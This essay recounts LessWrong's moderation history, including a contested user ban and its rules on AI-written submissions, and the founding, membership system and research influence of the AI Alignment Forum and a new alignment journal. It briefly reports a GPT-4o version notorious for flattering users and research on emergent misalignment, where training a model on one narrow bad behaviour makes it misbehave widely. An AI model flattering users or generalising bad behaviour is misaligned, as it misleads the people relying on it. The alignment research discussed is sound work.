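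The friend also uses the 2017 plan to argue against the ban. Habryka had quoted Salamon on the community's need for one place where everyone could talk, but in 2025 he reassured unhappy users that they could discuss ideas in many other places on the internet. If LessWrong is meant to be the community's shared home, the friend argues, banning a long-standing member needs a much better reason than it would on a private forum. The friend thinks that authors' power to block the member was enough.

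Habryka had a reasonable answer to this last point, since blocking someone doesn't protect you much if he then tells everyone you did it out of cowardice. But a narrower penalty could have dealt with that, such as barring Achmiz from other people's posts, which Arnold had considered in 2023. Arnold also wrote then that the site was less fragile than in 2018, when he had feared that annoying commenters could kill it, so the heaviest punishment came when the danger was smaller. Habryka's evidence that Achmiz drove writers away is mostly complaints and conversations, and nobody has counted the writers who left or the mistakes Achmiz caught.

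Habryka considered setting up an independent panel for cases like this, but he expected its members to make only a half-hearted effort because they would have little stake in the outcome. Instead he took personal responsibility, promised to wait at least a few days before banning any established user, and let Achmiz publish a defence. Anyone still unhappy could ask Yudkowsky or Lightcone's board to replace him. This is the clear ownership that Alexandros had asked for in 2016, and it does get decisions made, but it also means that one person made the case against Achmiz, judged it and chose the penalty. A user replying to *Banning Said Achmiz and broader thoughts on moderation* called the decision "a critical step backwards for this site".

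### AI-written submissions

Most moderation is much less dramatic, and a lot of it now consists of sorting through the AI-written submissions Habryka mentioned in his appeal for donations. Monthly rejections jumped in March 2025, which Lightcone Infrastructure blamed on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o notorious for flattering its users. The team built a new moderation screen, modelled on a fast email program, and improved its automatic detection of AI writing. Habryka said the screen had cut processing time by about 40%. If he meant time per submission, moderators still have 1.8 times as much work as before, because submissions have tripled.

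LessWrong's earlier policy allowed AI help if the author added significant value and the result didn't read like a typical AI assistant. In practice this amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones. In 2026 *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* replaced it. Authors must now put AI-generated text in a labelled block that names the model. They may use AI for research, light editing, transcription and word-for-word translation, but they can't let it rewrite several sentences in a row. First-time users get almost no allowance. The site now automatically rejects posts that score too high on its AI detector, even from established users, and the team lowered the threshold at the same time.

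The announcement justifies the policy by comparing AI writing to plagiarism. Besides stealing credit, plagiarism misleads readers about what the author believes. A reader who asks why an author is so confident of a claim may learn that the author didn't write the sentence and, on reflection, isn't confident of it at all.

Several users thought the rules too crude. One, who dictated drafts, had Google's Gemini turn them into prose in their own style and edited the result, feared having to label several popular posts as AI output. Moderators replied that light editing of a transcript was fine and that the detector wouldn't have flagged any of those posts. Another user, two-thirds of the way through a long series written in a similar way, said they would be very sad if the rules applied to it. They later reread the drafts, found them basically useless, and started rewriting everything by hand,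 though they mostly blamed their own dictation. This is only one case, but it supports the moderator who told people wanting to vouch for their own AI-assisted text that he didn't trust them to judge it correctly.

Karma doesn't solve the problem of AI-written posts. One moderator had seen obviously AI-written posts reach about 20 karma, and another said that high-karma users also misjudged AI text too often, though less often than newcomers. This counts against Habryka's original argument for weighted votes, at least for this kind of writing, because experience on the site doesn't reliably help people spot it.

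A harder objection is that the label may lead readers to skip good work. One user argued that people who produce useful research with AI should not also have to persuade others to read it despite the label. A moderator told them to look at the rejected posts and say whether allowing unmarked AI text would improve the site. That answer is good while most AI submissions are bad, but it will weaken as they improve. Other readers were less interested in knowing whether an AI wrote a post's sentences than whether it supplied the facts, which the rules don't require authors to disclose.

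The announcement doesn't give the rate at which the detector rejects human writing, which matters more now that the detector applies to everyone. The EA Forum uses detection more gently. It had asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some added needless notices and others understated their use. In July 2026 it began labelling posts automatically, using scores from the detector Pangram. If Pangram mistakes human writing for AI writing, the author gets an unfair label, but people can still read the post.

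## AI alignment research and the Alignment Forum

Habryka's 2017 overview hardly mentions artificial intelligence. It comes up mainly in quotations from Salamon about AI safety and from Alexander about topics that attract cranks. Habryka planned sections for meetups, short posts and site policy, but no separate site for AI research. The same team launched the Alignment Forum for that purpose thirteen months later.

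The AI Alignment Forum publishes technical work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It is a good test of the ideas in Habryka's 2017 overview, because a small group of specialists working on one problem resembles his example of physics much more than LessWrong's general readership does.

### The forum it replaced

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, already ran a site for this kind of work, the Agent Foundations Forum, which had opened to the public in March 2015 after several months of private use. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) lists eight early posts by six authors. In one of them, Nate Soares explains why an agent can't choose well just by asking what the world would be like given that it takes a certain action. Few people without a background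 in logic or decision theory could have joined the discussion.

The rules narrowed the discussion further. The welcome post originally excluded topics that nobody could yet usefully model with mathematics. A reader replying to *New forum for MIRI research* objected that this might rule out the informal thinking that has to come before a formal model, and might encourage people to add mathematics for show. The organisers replaced the rule with a list of welcome topics.

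Arnold wrote in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that the old site was somewhat hard to maintain and made it harder to bring in new researchers. It also covered only one approach to alignment, and Arnold thought people working on different approaches needed to talk to each other. Habryka recalled in his 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, that the field had mostly relied on personal conversations with a few core researchers, chiefly at MIRI, and with Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. Outsiders therefore had to know the right people. This problem was worse than the one Habryka had complained about with Facebook, because private conversations left no record for strangers to search.

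### Members, outsiders and two karma scores

Habryka, Pace and colleagues wrote in *Introducing the AI Alignment Forum (FAQ)* that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a journal or a conference, but that an online forum offered much faster and more comprehensive peer review. OpenAI, DeepMind and Christiano already had blogs about alignment, but none was set up for discussion among the 50 to 100 people in the field. Where discussion did happen, it was unclear what participants could assume everyone knew. A year earlier Habryka had held up physics and its journals as a model, and he now hoped a forum could fill the role of a journal.

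The Alignment Forum opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and launched fully on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page. Only members can post there directly. Everything they post also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can reply. Those replies, like other LessWrong posts, appear on the Alignment Forum only if a member promotes them.

A student with no connections can comment on a researcher's LessWrong post, and if an Alignment Forum member promotes the comment, it also appears on that forum. The student can then vote there and earn Alignment Forum karma, which is separate from LessWrong karma and reflects specialists' opinions. Habryka added in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that the system would automatically recommend people to the moderators as possible members if their contributions were promoted often and they earned enough of this karma.

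The Alignment Forum uses a stricter version of the filter described in "LW 2.0 Strategic Overview". Only a few dozen specialists can now promote a newcomer's work, and the low-quality comments that would drive them away stay on LessWrong.

Thirty-four people invited to the beta answered a survey about the design. Only one expected the link with LessWrong to make them contribute less, and the median answer was that it didn't matter. When rating how often they would like to see each type of content, they gave new theoretical research the highest score, 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for explanations and summaries of existing work. Because specialists want new results, the team had to arrange for somebody to write the explanations that newcomers need.

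### The three opening sequences

The team launched the site with three introductory sequences, releasing about a post a day for six to eight weeks. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote one of them, *Embedded Agency*, much of it as cartoons. Standard theories of rational choice treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game and can't be altered by it. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about. It is too small to hold a complete model of that world, and it may change its own code or build a successor. The sequence explains why this makes basic questions problematic, such as what would happen if the agent did something else.

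Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* is about supervising an AI whose work is too difficult for a person to check. A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, gives those to several copies of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. Together they can do more than the person or one assistant could alone. Developers then train a new assistant to give the same answers directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new one. Christiano hoped that each round would produce a more capable assistant that still did what the person wanted. However, small errors could build up over the rounds, and some questions may not break into parts.

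Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, wrote and compiled *Value Learning*, a sequence on whether an AI could work out what people want by watching them. Someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Their moves fit both explanations, so the AI needs some assumption about how people make mistakes before it can learn anything about their goals. The sequence also covers whether an AI needs a fixed goal at all.

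The sequences were useful to professionals as well as beginners. Shah, who worked on alignment full-time, said *Embedded Agency* had given him some actual understanding of what MIRI's research was about. If he had lacked that understanding, a student reading alone in 2017 had little chance of gaining it.

### Evidence that it helped

Habryka estimated in his 2024 appeal that learning AI alignment from public written material in 2017 was basically impossible, or took more than 200 hours. By 2020, he wrote, many people could do it in 20 to 30 hours by reading the best posts on LessWrong. He gave no method for either figure, and both depend heavily on what counts as having learned the field. Thirty hours may be enough to follow the main arguments but probably not to add to them.

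He also quoted Shah, by then at DeepMind, as writing in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". The praise is modest and comes from an informed source, though Shah had written some of those materials.

The best example in Habryka's appeal is a guide to Christiano's research that Alex Zhu published in 2018. Evan Hubinger, who later worked at Anthropic, said the guide made him feel for the first time that he understood Christiano's agenda as a whole, and was a major reason he came to work on it. Yudkowsky replied to the guide, and other researchers could read both the guide and his reply, which they could not have done if the exchange had been a private conversation.

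In at least one year, alarm may have drawn more people into the field than the introductory sequences did. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, said he would not be surprised if most people who entered between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of one Yudkowsky post, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", a deeply pessimistic essay about humanity's chances. Wentworth was going by occasional conversations.

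Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, collected more systematic evidence in autumn 2020. It asked about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work on humanity's long-term future, what had helped them have more impact. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose placed LessWrong in a second tier with OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality. On some measures, these three ranked level with the top group, which included the careers charity 80,000 Hours and Yudkowsky's own writing, and on others they ranked lower.

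LessWrong did better on cost-effectiveness. Open Philanthropy weighted the answers by how valuable it expected each respondent's work to be, and estimated that LessWrong 2.0 had cost $46 per point of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours. Only SPARC, a programme run mostly by volunteers, cost less, at $9.

But these results provide little evidence about the Alignment Forum. Rose thought most of the influences people reported happened between 2015 and 2018, and the Forum launched two months before that period ended. Some of the influence probably came from the old LessWrong.

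A second survey in 2023 covered the relevant years. Its roughly 350 respondents were asked to choose the four most important influences from a long list. LessWrong, not counting Yudkowsky's writing, got about 40 mentions, and Lightcone's other work got about 15. Habryka divided the totals by rough estimates of what each project had spent.

| | Mentions in 2023 | Mentions per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
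| 80,000 Hours | 125 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | 5.0 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | 3.6 |
| LessWrong and Lightcone | 55 | 6.8 |

Habryka called this an abuse of numbers and claimed only that Lightcone was competitive with the best projects. Open Philanthropy rounded the mentions to the nearest five, which could explain Lightcone's narrow lead. If the true total for LessWrong and Lightcone was 51, the last figure in the table would fall to 6.3.

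The larger problem is that Open Philanthropy invited people it already thought were doing promising work, so the surveys missed anyone whom LessWrong had put off the subject completely. Rose doubted that the surveys captured harm well. There were signs of some harm even among the people who stayed. In 2020, organisations and writing associated with the rationalist community around LessWrong tended to get negative responses more often than others.

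Rose still judged that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety. During Lightcone's fundraising, Rose had raised doubts about further spending, estimating that returns might diminish three to ten times more steeply than for many other grantees, though Rose called the number very made-up. On this view, the site could have been worth its cost so far even if another million dollars would not do much more good.

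### AI takes over LessWrong

Everything posted on the Alignment Forum is copied to LessWrong, so the new site was bound to change the old one. The 34 survey respondents predicted that together they would write about one post a day, or roughly 360 a year. That is equal to almost a quarter of the 1,500 or so LessWrong posts from 2018 that were eligible for the first annual Review. This was only a forecast, but it shows that a small group of specialists could noticeably change the mix of posts on LessWrong.

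The general public then became interested in AI too. Many of LessWrong's activity measures peaked in 2023, which Habryka attributed largely to ChatGPT, a long post by Yudkowsky on why AI was likely to be lethal, and Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. In his 2024 appeal, Habryka described AI and its long-term effects as the biggest topic on the site.

The team has mostly welcomed this. Habryka wrote in 2025 that much of Lightcone's work that year was meant to help humanity come to terms with powerful AI, though readers can set the frontpage to show fewer posts on AI, or none. One user argued that the site should not focus less on AI, because nobody can understand rationality without studying how intelligent systems work.

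That argument is too convenient, since many AI posts teach nothing about how to think. A better defence is that interest in AI now partly unites writers, which Alexander thought only Yudkowsky could do, because forecasters, mathematicians and people who write about institutions all have a reason to read each other's work on it. This also fits Salamon's reasons for wanting a single conversation, though people who came for other topics lose out.

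### Peer review, membership and shared assumptions

The founders' claim that a forum would provide better peer review has not convinced everyone. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are the managing editors of a new journal for alignment research. Its April 2026 plan, *An Alignment Journal*, grants that forums are extremely fast and that a few papers get deep scrutiny there, but describes the feedback on all but the most popular work as extremely uneven and hard for outsiders to interpret. Universities also give researchers little credit for informal reviewing, so experts have little reason to spend a week checking a stranger's proof.

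Defenders of the Forum can point to problems with the usual alternatives. Traditional journals are slow, and their reviewers often don't know the alignment literature. Machine-learning conferences draw on a limited pool of rushed reviewers and tend to favour better benchmark scores over understanding. The annual Review gives forum posts a second reading, but voters can like a post without having checked it. The Forum is good at getting quick reactions to an idea, but the critics seem right that it can't ensure that any particular piece of work gets a careful reader.

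Membership is harder to judge from outside, because Habryka and colleagues published an application form but no standard that applicants had to meet. They said that the group would grow "rarely and slowly", and that they wanted moderators from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Berkeley center to be able to invite people. They said outsiders could take part through LessWrong and earn their way in. That is more than most academic societies offer, but it depends on a member happening to read the right comment, and moderators still make the final decision without having to explain it.

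Comments can also be demoted, as when a critical comment disappeared from the Alignment Forum and stayed visible only on LessWrong. A user discussing the move hoped that everyone relevant to alignment could get value from the Forum, but said that pointing out a problem in a field's foundations can look a lot like low-effort criticism. The critic may have a good reason for preferring a different style of reasoning, but explaining it takes far longer than saying that one isn't convinced. Insiders who filter comments will therefore tend to remove the objections they most need to hear, even if everybody means well.

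Members of the Alignment Forum share some important beliefs. The launch FAQ said that the first priority was "obviously" to avert catastrophe from unaligned AI, but this may not be obvious to a researcher who doubts that such a catastrophe is likely. One longtime reader wrote that in 2019 people in the field had seemed to hold testable views that they would revise in light of new evidence. The reader was later shocked to conclude that some of them had built theories that no evidence could refute, but added that not everyone had made this mistake.

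Defenders reply that the Forum has never had a single party line. Its three opening sequences came from three organisations with different ideas about what to work on. Katja Grace's 2022 post "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" questioned the argument that AI threatens human survival. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, praised it and has repeatedly referred others to it. So members do read criticism of their central belief when someone they respect writes it at length. It is less clear whether they would read a stranger who raised the same doubts more briefly.

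### The Forum in 2026 and a journal after all

Researchers still use the Alignment Forum to announce projects and argue about them. Habryka said in 2024 that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong was written only for LessWrong. Christiano, for example, had his own blog but published "What Failure Looks Like", one of his most influential essays, only on the Alignment Forum. A year later, Habryka's examples of what had driven discussion on LessWrong in 2025 included a series of research releases from the leading AI companies on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. In that case, the forum hosted discussion of work that had appeared elsewhere. *An Alignment Journal* describes research as scattered across journals, conferences, workshops, preprints and forums, so by its account the field does not have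 the single hub the founders wanted.

Several people have tried to connect the Forum to academic publishing. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel (2025) described a conference journal intended to bridge the two, with nine workshop papers in its first issue. Its editors judge a paper less by its novelty than by whether at least a few researchers would find it significantly more useful than what already exists. The second ILIAD conference took place at Lighthaven, Lightcone's campus.

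Riedel and MacKinlay's journal grew out of this work. In their first announcement, also called *An Alignment Journal*, they aimed it at research that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference. The editors plan to pay reviewers. Under one proposed scheme, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, double the total for an excellent review, and extra for finishing early. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The editors expect to spend about $3,000 a paper, which they compare with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce.

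One reviewer of each accepted paper will also write a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. Authors who can't accept the wording may withdraw the paper. The editors tried this at the 2025 conference and found very little conflict, though reviewers who sent their first reports promptly were slow to answer authors afterwards. Authors and reviewers may use AI as much as they like, provided they take responsibility for the result. This policy is far more permissive than LessWrong's.

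The journal won't replace the Forum, because it excludes much of what people post there. *The Alignment Journal* (2026) says that a paper's main claim must still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark is removed from it. The editors will reject most tests of what a model can do, and most essays proposing a research agenda, unless they make a strong theoretical or conceptual contribution. Authors must also first post their work to a standard preprint server, so a forum post alone won't qualify. The editors still intend to announce submissions on the Forum and let researchers volunteer to review the ones that interest them.

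Christiano is on the advisory board. The senior editors include the Forum contributors Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet and the academics Andrew Saxe of University College London and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford. In the second half of 2026 the journal began inviting selected papers, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. A philanthropic fund is paying for its first year. If the journal continues to pay reviewers after that, it will need a steady donor, as LessWrong does.
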